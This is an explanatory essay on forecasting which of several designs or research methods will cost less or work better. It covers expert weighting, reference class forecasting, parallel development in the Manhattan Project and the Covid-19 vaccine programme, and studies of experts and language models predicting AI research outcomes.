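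The outcomes for the client's own questions are seldom known, but they were for one of the 45 panels. Five specialists at a property investment firm answered 16 test questions about published office rents in Dutch cities and predicted 15 rents for the firm's own buildings. The calibration score on the test questions was 0.33 for the weighted combination and 0.06 for the plain average. When the analysts added the firm's rents a year later, the scores were 0.82 and 0.005, so the advantage carried over to new questions.

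But this success was fragile. The weighted combination was just one portfolio manager's forecast, and removing any one of eight of the test questions would have changed it considerably. The plain average's medians were also slightly closer to the actual rents. The plain average scored badly because only four of the 16 test rents were above its medians, when about eight should have been. Cooke's score measures how often the true value falls in each interval, not how far it is from the median. Someone who wants to know which of two designs will be cheaper may care more about that distance.

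In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen tested whether weighting experts by their performance on test questions improves predictions. He removed one question at a time, used the rest to set the experts' weights, and predicted the missing answer. He found no significant advantage over a plain average. Defenders of weighting replied that this test is biased against it, because removing a question that an expert answered very badly raises that expert's weight in the prediction for that same question.

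In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) held back more questions at once. For 33 panels from 2006 to 2015, they set the experts' weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. The score was calibration multiplied by information, and the weighted combination scored higher than the plain average on 26 panels. That would happen less than 0.1% of the time if the methods were equally good. The weighted combination scored higher because its ranges were much narrower, although its calibration on the held-back questions was worse than the plain average's.

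The better method depends on the use. An owner setting a reserve against overruns may prefer the average because its ranges are wider and more reliable. When the owner has to choose between designs, however, very wide ranges can overlap so much that they hide a real difference. Neither method measures how an expert's errors about one design are related to errors about the other, although that relationship strongly affects the chance of ranking the designs correctly. Cooke and Goossens call such dependence perhaps the greatest unsolved problem in the field.

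The choice of test questions also matters. For a panel on space debris, analysts asked how many tracked particles entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the figures varied almost at random, so the test revealed little about the experts' ability to forecast future debris. General-knowledge questions can't replace questions from an expert's own field, because doing well on them doesn't predict performance in that field. Writing good questions is part of why a study takes one to three months of work.

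Some analysts weight experts so that the result represents the whole scientific community. The committee that reviewed the two American earthquake studies had this aim, and suggested that an outlier on a panel of five might deserve a weight of 1/100 rather than 1/5. In the earlier example of five experts, one of whom put the risk 100 times higher than the rest did, that weight would lower the average from about 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 50,000. Cooke would instead check how the outlier did on the test questions, because a lone dissenter may be the best forecaster on the panel.

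### Starting from finished projects

Reference class forecasting relies less on the experts' own estimate. The analyst gathers a set of similar, finished projects, called a reference class, and divides each project's actual cost by its estimated cost to get a cost factor. The analyst then finds the factor that would have covered half of the projects, or 80% of them, and multiplies the new estimate by it. This corrects for optimism without anyone having to identify its cause.

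Suppose engineers estimate that a dam will cost €1 billion. *Should we build more large dams?* found a median overrun of 27%, which would bring the cost to €1.27 billion. Two in ten dams cost more than double their estimates, and one in ten cost more than triple.

| Chance that the budget is enough | Cost factor | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.27 | €1.27 billion |
| 80% | 2.0 | €2.0 billion |
| 90% | 3.0 | €3.0 billion |

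The forecast depends on which dams the analyst includes in the class. If the new dam is in Canada, one analyst could use North American dams, whose average overrun was 11%, and forecast a cost of €1.11 billion. Another could doubt that the regional difference is real and use all dams, whose average overrun was 96%, and forecast €1.96 billion.

The choice of reference class can reverse a ranking. Suppose the alternative to the dam is a gas-fired plant estimated to cost €1.4 billion. Fossil-fuel plants exceed their estimates by a little under 20% on average, so the expected cost is between €1.6 billion and €1.7 billion. The dam is cheaper to build than the plant if the analyst uses North American dams, but more expensive if the analyst uses all dams. Both choices follow the procedure correctly, so someone who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing the class. The owner should therefore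 have the class chosen before anyone sees how it affects the comparison.

People sometimes resist the method by saying their project is unique. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) discuss the reply that every event is unique in some way, and that uniqueness depends on how one defines the reference class. The Fehmarnbelt tunnel is unique as an immersed tunnel of its length and depth, but it is also one of many tunnels and thousands of transport projects. Broadening the class provides more data but makes the data less relevant.

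New technology makes this trade-off much harder. A small modular reactor could be grouped with nuclear plants, which cost 2.2 times their estimates on average, or with mass-produced goods. Solar farms, the clearest example of such goods, cost 1.01 times their estimates. An estimate of €1 billion therefore becomes either €2.2 billion or €1.01 billion. Choosing between the groups means predicting whether factory production will work for reactors, which is what the experts disagreed about.

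Analysts can avoid an all-or-nothing choice of class by adjusting for measured features, as Merrow and colleagues did for chemical plants with the share of the cost in unproven technology. This adjustment still requires past projects that vary enough in those features. Analysts who lack such projects can at least calculate the result for several plausible classes. If the same design is cheaper in all of them, the ranking doesn't depend on which of those classes is used.

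Governments have used the method. The UK's Department for Transport introduced it for large transport projects in 2004, and its guidance added 40% to the estimate for a rail project to give a 50% chance of staying within budget, or 57% for an 80% chance. The figures for roads were 15% and 32%. At a 50% chance, a road estimated at £110 million would rise to £127 million and a railway estimated at £100 million would rise to £140 million, making the road the cheaper option.

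Smaller overruns don't prove that a rule for raising budgets worked. Raising the budget reduces the overrun even if the project costs as much as before, and a contractor who knows about the larger budget may find ways to spend it. A better test is whether about 80% of projects stay within budgets that were supposed to be enough 80% of the time. That test checks only the level of the costs, so it can't show whether the adjusted estimates led anyone to choose a better design.

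### Briefings, workshops and interviews

Other researchers have tried to improve the experts' own thinking. Savage and colleagues suspected that people who know a technology well pay too little attention to what happens outside the laboratory. In a pilot experiment, forecasters who were briefed on policy, economic and social influences on a technology's future gave wider ranges than forecasters who received no help.

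Wider ranges are an improvement only if the original ranges were too narrow, as experts' ranges usually are. The experiment did not show that forecasts became more accurate, and Savage and colleagues claim only that their approach might improve them. They propose going back and forth between technical experts and people who understand public policy and how technologies spread. In a comparison of designs, consulting the second group may change the expected ranking as well as widen the ranges. For example, an import tariff on solar panels would raise the cost of solar power but not of nuclear power.

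Group discussion can also widen ranges. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts* describes a study that collected experts' estimates of environmental risks in New Zealand bays before and after a workshop. The experts gave wider ranges afterwards, which the paper presents as evidence that workshops can reduce overconfidence. But it is hard to tell from a before-and-after comparison how much of the change came from the discussion and how much from answering the same questions twice. More agreement isn't always an improvement either, since experts who have talked to one another may come to share a mistake.

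Accuracy is easier to test on questions that resolve quickly. Mellers et al. entered a tournament in which several research groups forecast world events and competed on the same measure of accuracy. They randomly assigned forecasters to test the effects of training, teamwork and tracking (grouping the best performers together). They combined these methods with statistical formulas and produced the best forecasts two years in a row.

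Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of people who chose to take a course with people who didn't. But the winning result came from the whole package, including the formulas, so it doesn't show how much training alone achieved. The forecasters also found out how accurate they had been while the tournament was still running. Final construction costs take so long to become known that tracking the best performers and practising would both help much less.

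The format of a survey can change experts' forecasts. Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence*, combined 16 elicitations in which 169 experts had forecast the 2030 costs of nuclear power, solar power, biofuels, bioelectricity and carbon capture. Experts interviewed in person gave wider ranges than those who answered online or by post. Their best-case estimates, set so that actual costs had only a 10% chance of being lower, were also more optimistic.

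Experts from companies were also generally more confident than those from universities and the public sector, and Europeans were more confident than Americans, although the effects varied by technology. Nemet and colleagues also found that experts became less certain when asked to assume more public spending on research. That is reasonable if research might produce either a breakthrough or nothing, but it means a government can't expect a bigger research budget to make the forecasts more precise.

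This last finding seems to depend on the sample. In another version of the analysis, with 19 elicitations and 215 experts, Nemet and colleagues found that research spending had no effect on confidence. The effect of interviewing people in person was the same in both versions, so it deserves more trust.

Differences in survey format and in the mix of experts can distort a comparison between technologies. Suppose researchers interview nuclear experts in person and send solar experts an online form. The best case for nuclear will tend to look better partly because of the interviews, and a government looking for possible breakthroughs might fund the wrong programme. Using the same format and a similar mix of experts for every technology would remove much of this distortion, but researchers would still need the actual costs in 2030 to tell which format gives more accurate answers.

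Researchers also have to decide how much of the calculation to leave to the expert. Verdolini and colleagues note that the total cost of electricity is the most useful figure for a decision, but it depends on both engineering and economics, and few people know both well. An engineer can better estimate the efficiency of a solar cell or the price of an inverter, the device that converts a panel's current for the grid. But calculating a useful total may take so many of these detailed questions that the experts run out of time. Breaking the cost into parts can help researchers compare designs, because it shows which parts the designs share and which could change their cost ranking.

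### Asking about the design instead of its cost

An expert may know exactly how a new machine works without knowing what the thousandth one will cost. Direct air capture plants, which remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, are too few to provide a reliable cost trend. In *Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) therefore based their forecasts on characteristics of the technology that experts can describe.

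In one method, analysts divide a plant into components, and experts rate how complex each component's design is and how much builders have to customise it for each site. These ratings matter because simple, standard products have generally become cheaper faster than complex, customised ones. The analysts then find mature technologies with similar ratings, use their observed learning rates to project each component's cost, and add up the results.

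Suppose a plant costs €100 million, of which €60 million pays for mass-produced units with a learning rate of 20% and €40 million for custom construction with a rate of 5%. After five doublings, the units cost €20 million and the construction €31 million, so the total falls by about half. Applying the 20% rate to the whole plant would have predicted a fall of two-thirds. Construction also grows from 40% to about 61% of the cost, so a mistake about its learning rate matters more the further ahead the forecast goes.

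Sievert and colleagues checked the method against past solar and wind costs before applying it to three kinds of direct air capture. The check is useful but in some respects easy, because solar and wind are famous successes. A good test would also include technologies that disappointed their supporters. Raters today also know that solar panels became cheap, which may make the panels seem simpler than they did in 1980. Expert ratings recorded before the costs fell would be much better evidence.

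The complexity-rating method also predicts only how fast a cost falls. To predict which technology will be cheaper, analysts still need a starting cost and a production forecast for each, as with any experience curve.

A recent application to geothermal power, which generates electricity from underground heat, produced a forecast that conflicts with the views of another group of experts. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) covers all 514 geothermal plants built over seventy years, 206 of which have cost data. Nearly all use hydrothermal systems, which need hot rock that already contains water and lets it flow. Their learning rate was −20%, so costs rose by about 20% with each doubling of capacity. The 90% range is wide, from −41% to −3%.

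The worldwide figure combines countries with very different learning rates, including 18% in the United States, −36% in Indonesia and −53% in New Zealand. Interviews with 51 experts help explain why experience didn't make plants cheaper everywhere. Developers used the best sites first, so later plants often had cooler or deeper resources. Rock and regulations also varied so much that crews had to adapt each project, and much of what a drilling crew learned stayed with that crew.

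Supporters have higher hopes for two newer geothermal designs, which could work in more places than hydrothermal plants. Enhanced geothermal systems fracture the rock so that water can flow through it, and closed-loop systems circulate a fluid through sealed wells. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* concludes from expert ratings of the designs' characteristics that their costs may fall faster than hydrothermal costs within suitable countries, but that a rapid worldwide fall like those of other renewables is unlikely.

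The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, had asked experts about costs directly and in 2024 projected falls of up to 80% by 2035. At the 18% learning rate of American hydrothermal plants, an 80% fall would require capacity to double about eight times, to roughly 280 times its starting level. A technology with only a few plants can double its capacity several times quickly, so this isn't impossible, but it would have to happen in about a decade. If costs do fall by 80%, the method based on design features will have missed the kind of breakthrough it was meant to help identify.

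## Developing several approaches before choosing one

When nobody has built anything like a proposed design, even the best experts may have little to base a forecast on. The project's owner can instead start work on several designs and choose one after seeing how each turns out, which is called parallel development. Economists at RAND worked out much of the theory around 1960, partly because their colleagues Marshall and Meckling had found early estimates for Air Force weapons very unreliable.

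### Bridges and fighter aircraft

*The Decision Making Problem in Development* (Klein, 1962) compares building a bridge with developing a fighter aircraft. Bridge engineers study the site, the traffic and the stresses beforehand, and a good design seldom changes much during construction. Fighter developers have to find out what is possible as they go. Of six fighters Klein examined, four ended up with different engines from those planned and three with different electronics. Five needed extensive changes to the airframe. Only one had the technology and role its planners intended.

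Developers can pay to reduce their uncertainty before choosing a design. Suppose a system costs $100 million to develop. If engineers learn nothing useful until they have spent it all, the buyer can only pick the design with the best estimate. But if spending $15 million or $20 million on each design reveals most of what the buyer needs to know, it makes sense to start several and drop the weak ones. Klein compared this to solving a crime by eliminating suspects.

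Klein thought early learning was common. Testing a preliminary jet engine cost perhaps $5 million to $15 million and predicted the final performance much better than a design study did. In seven of eight missile programmes, forecasts of the completion date improved fairly steadily as work went on.

The economist Frederic Scherer replied, in a comment published with Klein's paper, that developers soon find out whether a design works and roughly how well. Their cost estimates improve more gradually, and reliability and operating costs often remain uncertain until late in development. If Scherer was right, early prototypes are a good guide to which designs will work, a weaker guide to which will be cheaper, and a poor guide to which will be safer. Klein's own evidence on radar is consistent with this. In ten of twelve programmes, developers spent several times as much after the first full-scale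 test as before it.

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) argued that the Air Force had most reason to develop designs in parallel when it wanted a large technical advance, it was very unsure which option was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system.

### How many approaches to fund

Suppose each approach succeeds with probability p, the approaches are independent, and one success is enough. All n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so

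chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The last approach matters only if all the others fail, so it adds p(1 − p)^(n−1) to the chance of success. An owner should fund another approach as long as this amount, multiplied by the benefit of success, exceeds the approach's cost. The table shows the result when p is 0.3, success is worth 100 and each approach costs 5.

| Approaches | Chance of at least one success | Expected benefit added by the last one | Total expected benefit minus cost |
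|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 51% | 21.0 | 41.0 |
| 3 | 66% | 14.7 | 50.7 |
| 4 | 76% | 10.3 | 56.0 |
| 5 | 83% | 7.2 | 58.2 |
| 6 | 88% | 5.04 | 58.2 |
| 7 | 92% | 3.5 | 56.8 |

Net benefit is greatest with six approaches, but four already give 96% of that maximum, so an owner who is unsure of p loses little by stopping at four. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that RAND's researchers similarly concluded that the value of further approaches falls quickly after three or four. The owner should fund more approaches if success is worth more, for example twelve if it is worth 1,000.

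Developing several approaches makes the experts' task easier, because they only need to shortlist at least one that works instead of naming the winner.

### Shared causes of failure

The formula overstates the chance of success when one mistake could defeat every approach. Suppose all the approaches depend on the same scientific assumption, which has a 50% chance of being wrong. If it is right, each approach succeeds with probability 0.6. Each one still has a 30% chance overall, but now

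chance that at least one succeeds = 0.5 × (1 − 0.4^n).

The chance of success can't exceed 50%, however many approaches the owner funds. The second approach adds 12 to the expected benefit and the third adds only 4.8, so the owner should fund two approaches instead of six.

One approach's failure can also make the others more likely to succeed. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, note that a scientific problem sometimes has only one right solution, and nobody knows which it is. If exactly one of three equally promising approaches must work, funding all three guarantees success. If each instead had an independent one-in-three chance, at least one would work about 70% of the time.

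Dasgupta and Maskin also argue that competing teams choose projects that are too similar. Suppose two rivals share a prize if both succeed. If one team switches to a less similar approach, the chance that at least one of them succeeds rises, but the rival gets half of that gain while the team that switched bears any extra cost alone. A funder who wants variety may therefore have to pay for it instead of relying on competition.

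### Starting together or one after another

Nelson illustrated parallel development with a hypothetical fighter programme. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months and shows whether its design is good or poor. There is a 40% chance that the design is good and needs another $50 million and 20 months to complete, and a 60% chance that it is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force then completes one design, choosing a good one if it has found any.

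Scherer pointed out in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011) that Nelson had left out the option of building prototypes one at a time and stopping at the first good one. The table adds this option, and its last column counts each month of development as costing $1 million, as Nelson did.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
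| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one at a time | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, because the second makes the Air Force less likely to end up with a poor design. Building up to three, one after another, is the cheapest plan but also the slowest. It is the best of these plans if finishing a month sooner is worth less than about $0.5 million.

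An owner can also combine the two methods by trying a batch of approaches at once and starting another batch only if the first fails entirely. Scherer calculated the most profitable plans for a case where each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success earns $25,000 a year until year 25. If all the trials have to run in the first year, the best number is 108, which gives a 66% chance that at least one succeeds. If they can be spread over two years, the best plan allows up to 174 trials and raises that chance to 83%. The second batch is often unnecessary, so the expected number of trials is only about 123.

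The two-year plan was much more profitable than the one-year plan, but allowing a third or fourth year added little. Scherer assumed that researchers learn nothing from failed trials. If they do learn from them, waiting becomes more attractive, though parallel work also becomes more attractive if teams can help each other. In earlier work, he also suggested starting with a small batch of trials and making later batches larger, since the later ones may never be needed.

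### The routes to an atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium had to be made in nuclear reactors, which did not yet exist.

In May 1942 James Conant, one of the programme's scientific leaders, considered five methods equally promising. According to Scherer, each was expected to cost about $100 million. Conant warned that dropping some of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously", because unforeseen delays could easily add six months or a year. A committee recommended on 23 May that all the methods under consideration, which did not include thermal diffusion, go ahead as fast as possible.

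The table combines the accounts of Scherer, Lenfle and the Department of Energy's *More Uranium Research*.

| Route | Outlook in 1941–42 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through a fine barrier | A favourite in December 1941, but nobody had a barrier that worked | Produced partly enriched uranium from early 1945 |
| Centrifuge, which spins the gas | The other favourite in December 1941, but might need tens of thousands of machines | Cancelled in November 1942 |
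| Electromagnetic separation | A possible short cut by March 1942 | Did the last stage of enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb |
| Thermal diffusion, which uses a temperature difference | Few positive results | Added in 1944 as the first stage of enrichment |
| Plutonium from reactors | Possibly quicker, if engineers could make and extract enough | Supplied the Nagasaki bomb, after a change of bomb design |

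The centrifuge failed because severe vibration kept breaking its parts, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme. Conant's committee dropped it before a production plant was built, which avoided most of the expected $100 million cost. The programme built full-scale plants for the other three routes without building pilot plants first. This saved time but gave up the cheap early information that Klein's argument depends on.

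The most serious surprise came in 1944, when the Los Alamos laboratory found that plutonium from a reactor split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples. Most of the laboratory's work had gone into a bomb that would use a gun to fire one piece of plutonium into another. With reactor plutonium, this bomb would have fizzled before the pieces came together. A small group had been working on a backup that used explosives to crush a ball of plutonium. In July Los Alamos moved most of its staff to this implosion design, and a year later it worked. Without the backup, the whole investment in plutonium could have been lost.

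The uranium routes were also in trouble by then, because none had enriched the material enough. Lenfle emphasizes that the project's leaders rescued them by combining methods that had been competing. They brought back thermal diffusion, fed its output into the gaseous diffusion plant, and sent the result to the electromagnetic plant for the final stage. The simple formula cannot represent this solution, because it counts each approach as a separate success or failure.

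The experts' early rankings would have been a poor basis for choosing one route. Scherer reports that the order changed several times between 1940 and 1943. If the leaders had kept only the two favourites of December 1941, they would have lost one within a year and waited until 1945 for the other to produce anything. The centrifuge couldn't be ready in time for the war, but its supporters were right about its long-term promise, since it later became the preferred method of poorer countries.

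### Six vaccines against Covid-19

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to get Covid-19 vaccines developed and manufactured quickly. Developing a vaccine typically takes about ten years or longer, according to HSToday, but the government wanted the first doses by January 2021.

*Operation Warp Speed* (2021), by the federal audit agency GAO, describes six vaccine candidates based on three types of technology. Two were mRNA vaccines, which give cells instructions for making a viral protein. Two used a harmless virus to deliver similar instructions, and two contained the protein itself. Nobody had yet licensed an mRNA vaccine for any disease, so it was hard to predict how well that type would work.

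Both mRNA vaccines, from Moderna and from Pfizer and BioNTech, showed about 95% efficacy and received emergency authorisation in December 2020. By August 2021 a third vaccine had authorisation, according to GAO's online tracker. Wikipedia's *Operation Warp Speed* reports that the makers of one of the protein vaccines postponed it in December 2020 because it produced too weak an immune response in older people.

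Picking one candidate at random would have given a one-in-three chance of choosing one authorised by January 2021. Picking two would have given a 60% chance of including at least one, and picking three an 80% chance. Experts might have done better than random, but the government didn't have to rely on their doing so.

The six candidates used different technologies, but their chances of success were not fully independent. All of them trained the immune system to recognise the same part of the virus, its spike protein. If targeting the spike protein had given no protection, all six would have failed.

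By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing the vaccines, less than 1% of the more than $2 trillion in relief that Congress had approved that March. The candidates that failed or came late account for only part of the $13 billion. The government also paid some companies to start large-scale manufacturing during the trials, knowing that it might have to throw the doses away. Having more than one successful vaccine also helped, because no company could make enough doses quickly. The two companies with authorised vaccines had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021, less than a third of what they were due to deliver by the end of March.

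The bomb and the vaccines are famous partly because they succeeded, so we can't judge from them how often parallel development is worthwhile. Speed was also enormously valuable in both cases, and governments were willing to pay almost anything for it. Few owners of a power plant or a sea crossing are in that position.

### When parallel development stops paying

Developing several approaches is least useful when a prototype costs nearly as much as the finished system. Nobody could build a cheap prototype of the Fehmarnbelt tunnel, for example. In Nelson's example, a second prototype cuts the expected cost of later development by $12 million and saves 7.2 months. If a month is worth $1 million, the second prototype is worth building only if it costs less than $19.2 million.

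When the owner will buy many copies, however, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* suggests that it can make sense to develop several systems completely, compare their performance and production costs, and order only the best. If each of 1,000 aircraft would cost $1 million less in one design than in another, finding that out before ordering is worth up to $1 billion.

Building several prototypes can lose most of its benefit if the owner commits to one design too early. The Commission on Government Procurement (1972), which reviewed how American agencies buy things, found that military agencies were still choosing the technical approach before companies began to compete, so the competing prototypes differed little in cost or technology. Such prototypes are also likely to share causes of failure, so a second one adds less than the formula gives.

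Sponsors may also refuse to end a losing project. Conant called the centrifuge the "weakest horse" in October 1942, but the Nuclear Museum describes a long and bitter struggle to end work on it. In Nelson's example, finishing the losing fighter as well would cost another $50 million to $100 million, far more than the $2 million that a second prototype was expected to save. Sponsors can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand which results will end a project. But thermal diffusion was useful two years after the bomb project's leaders had passed it over, so keeping the staff and records of a rejected approach can be worthwhile.

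Skilled people may be scarcer than money. In his comment on Klein, Scherer warned that too many approaches would spread the best engineers thinly and overload the managers who had to choose between them. Suppose one strong team has a 50% chance of success, but splitting it between two designs lowers the chance for each to 30%. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one design succeeds is 51%, hardly better than with the undivided team. Trancik, Baker and colleagues (2025) say in *Informed investments in clean energy technologies* that when analysts can't make quantitative forecasts, it is often appropriate to invest in every energy technology until more is known. This advice calls for caution because it works best when each technology still gets enough money and talent to succeed.

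### More chances of harm

An owner needs only one approach to succeed and can abandon the rest, but abandoning an approach doesn't undo an accident it has already caused. If each approach independently has a probability q of causing serious harm, then

chance that at least one causes serious harm = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each approach independently has a 1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one of six does is 5.9%. The formula is the same as the one for success, but here each additional approach increases the risk of harm. This applies to any approaches that can do harm before someone stops them, possibly including competing AI development paths.

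The risk can change how many approaches are worth funding. In the earlier example, success was worth 100, each approach cost 5, and the best number to fund was six. Suppose each approach also has a 1% chance of causing harm valued at 1,000. The third approach still adds 14.7 to the expected benefit, but it now adds 14.8 in cost and expected harm, so the best number falls to two.

Trying more varied approaches improves the chance of finding one that works, but it also adds ways for something to go wrong. If the same flaw would make all six approaches cause harm or none of them, the chance of any harm stays at 1% instead of rising to 5.9%, although the damage could be greater if all six caused harm at once.

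Trying approaches one at a time reduces the risk, because the owner can stop at the first success. If each has a 30% chance of success, an owner prepared to try six will need only about three on average, and the chance of serious harm falls from 5.9% to about 2.9%. Small early tests also help. The vaccine companies worked fast, but they all collected safety data from a small number of people before starting trials with thousands.

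Developing several designs could in principle let the owner pick the safest, if testing is harmless and only the chosen design goes into service. But a few prototypes rarely run long enough to reveal small differences in risk, so the owner will probably have to choose on performance and cost and rely on experts' forecasts for safety.

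## How well AI researchers predict which method will work better

AI researchers often learn how the alternative method would have performed, whereas engineers almost never find out what a rejected design would have cost. This is because trying a new AI method may take only weeks, and AI papers usually report results for several rival methods on the same tests.

### Forty-five pairs of ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) turned published comparisons into a forecasting test in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. Each question describes two methods without their results, and the forecaster predicts which one won on more benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to score AI systems. For example, a question might compare two ways to trick a chatbot into answering requests it should refuse, where the better method succeeds more often. Both methods come from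 the same paper, so the same team tested them under the same conditions.

The human forecasters were 25 language-processing researchers, five for each of five topics. About two-thirds had published on their topic. They spent an average of nine minutes on each answer, and the majority answer in each group of five counted as the panel's forecast. The study compared these forecasts with those of a language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text. The model had been fine-tuned, or given extra training, on this task and could search earlier papers.

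| Forecaster | Correct, out of 45 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 | 48.9% | 35–63% |
| Best expert on each topic, picked afterwards | 27 | 60.0% | – |
| Fine-tuned model with paper search | 29 | 64.4% | 50–77% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the panels showed no sign of skill, but 45 pairs are too few to rule skill out. Panels that pick the better method 60% of the time would still get 22 or fewer right in about 9% of tests of this size.

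The 60% for the best expert on each topic is no evidence of skill, because Wen and colleagues picked these experts by their scores on the same pairs. If five people guess at random on nine pairs, the luckiest gets 69% right on average.

The model predicted seven more of the 45 pairs correctly than the experts' majority vote did. Two equally good forecasters whose errors are unrelated would differ by at least that much about one time in seven, so these pairs alone are weak evidence that the model is better than the experts.

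The experts agreed with their own panel's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected from five people flipping coins. They shared some opinions, but not many, and these did not help them predict which method would work better. One may have been a preference for impressive mathematics. When the more mathematically complex method was the worse one, the experts were often misled but the model was not. This finding rests on only some of the 45 pairs, so it is even less certain than the main result.

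### What the model learned from past results

The model was fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs and their results. It was right on 77% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs, far too often to be luck. Without fine-tuning, it scored about 52%, and other leading models of early 2025 did no better.

Wen and colleagues showed the model each pair twice, reversing the order of the methods, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. A model that guessed randomly each time would score 25%, while one that always followed an irrelevant rule, such as choosing the shorter description, could score about 50%. The model's 52% may therefore reflect either some knowledge with inconsistent answers or a consistent but useless preference. The experts had to be right only once, so this scoring method put the model at a disadvantage.

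The paper doesn't make clear how hard the experts' 45 pairs were. Its introduction calls them "challenging", but its account of the method says only that the researchers sampled them by topic. A model that is right 77% of the time would get 29 or fewer out of 45 only about 4% of the time, so these pairs were probably harder than average. The experts, who never tried the full set, might have done better on it.

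The researchers also tested the model on 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas, which could not have appeared in its training data. It got 21 right, or 63.6%. This result is promising, but the 95% interval runs from 47% to 78%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses a larger collection of 11,488 pairs of research ideas, drawn from leaderboards, which are public tables that rank methods by benchmark score. On the 869 pairs kept for testing, a small fine-tuned model was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a much larger model without fine-tuning.

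A forecaster who always picked the newer method, and guessed when both methods dated from the same year, would score about 67% on the test pairs. The newer method won in 55% of them and the older one in 21%, and the rest were same-year pairs. The descriptions omit dates, but a model may be able to infer them from the techniques. The fine-tuned model used more than recency, because it was right on 70% of the pairs in which the older method won. It scored 65% on same-year pairs, which are probably closest to a real choice between two new ideas.

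The fine-tuned model was also more accurate when the two methods' scores were further apart (about 85%) than when they were close (71%), which fits the ranking formula for cost estimates. Its skill was partly limited to its own field. On 705 pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis, the best fine-tuned version scored 49% under the same strict rule that an answer must be right in both orders.

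Mule and colleagues also tested their models on the pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected. The best one scored 67.5%. They compare this with the 51% scored by a model without fine-tuning, but the earlier fine-tuned model, which scored 77%, is a fairer comparison. Their study compared models only with each other, so it doesn't show how experts would do on a larger set of pairs.

### Experts who agree and experts who know

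In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and measures which works better. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 people with at least two years' experience with such tests predicted the results of 50 of them. They were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50.

Unlike the AI researchers, these experts agreed strongly with one another. The correlation between their judgements was 0.54, and the number of independent opinions on the panel was therefore only

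15 ÷ (1 + 14 × 0.54) = 1.8.

The majority vote gave the panel's shared errors the appearance of a consensus.

Scientists do better than chance on some prediction tasks. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, showed 171 neuroscientists two versions of a study's summary, one with the real result and one with an altered one. The neuroscientists picked the real one 63.4% of the time, and language models averaged 81.4%. Those who rated themselves most expert on the study in question did only slightly better than the full group, at 66.2%. The neuroscientists were right more often when they felt surer.

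Wen and colleagues consider this task much easier than their own. The summary's background and methods give clues about which result is real, and Luo and colleagues found that language models did much worse without that context. A researcher choosing between two untested methods has no real result to recognise.

### Ratings before and after the experiments

Published comparisons leave out most ideas that failed. To avoid this problem, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, paid researchers to carry out 43 ideas for better ways of instructing language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a language model had written the other 24. Each researcher received a random idea on a preferred topic, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Reviewers had scored the original proposals, and a new group scored the finished work. Neither the researchers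 nor the new reviewers knew who had written each idea.

| Average score, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effectiveness, from the proposal | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Effectiveness, from the results | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall score, from the proposal | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Overall score, from the finished work | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Reviewers rated the AI ideas above the human ideas on paper, but the AI ideas did worse in practice. The order reversed because reviewers had overrated the AI ideas by more than the human ideas. Cost rankings can reverse in the same way when a novel design exceeds its estimate by more than a familiar one. The larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is statistically significant, but the human ideas' final lead is not if each idea counts once, so the two groups may have been equally good.

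Reviewers predicted the average effectiveness of the human ideas almost perfectly but showed no ability to tell which ones would work best. The correlation between early and late effectiveness scores was 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas. For excitement about the AI ideas, it was −0.32. The result for human ideas is the opposite of what happened at Panama, where engineers badly underestimated the cost of both canals but probably ranked them correctly.

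These correlations are imprecise because there were so few ideas. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.17 correlation runs from about −0.25 to 0.54. Reviewers also disagree about finished papers, which would hide part of any real link. The early scores may therefore carry some information, but they are a poor basis for choosing one idea over another.

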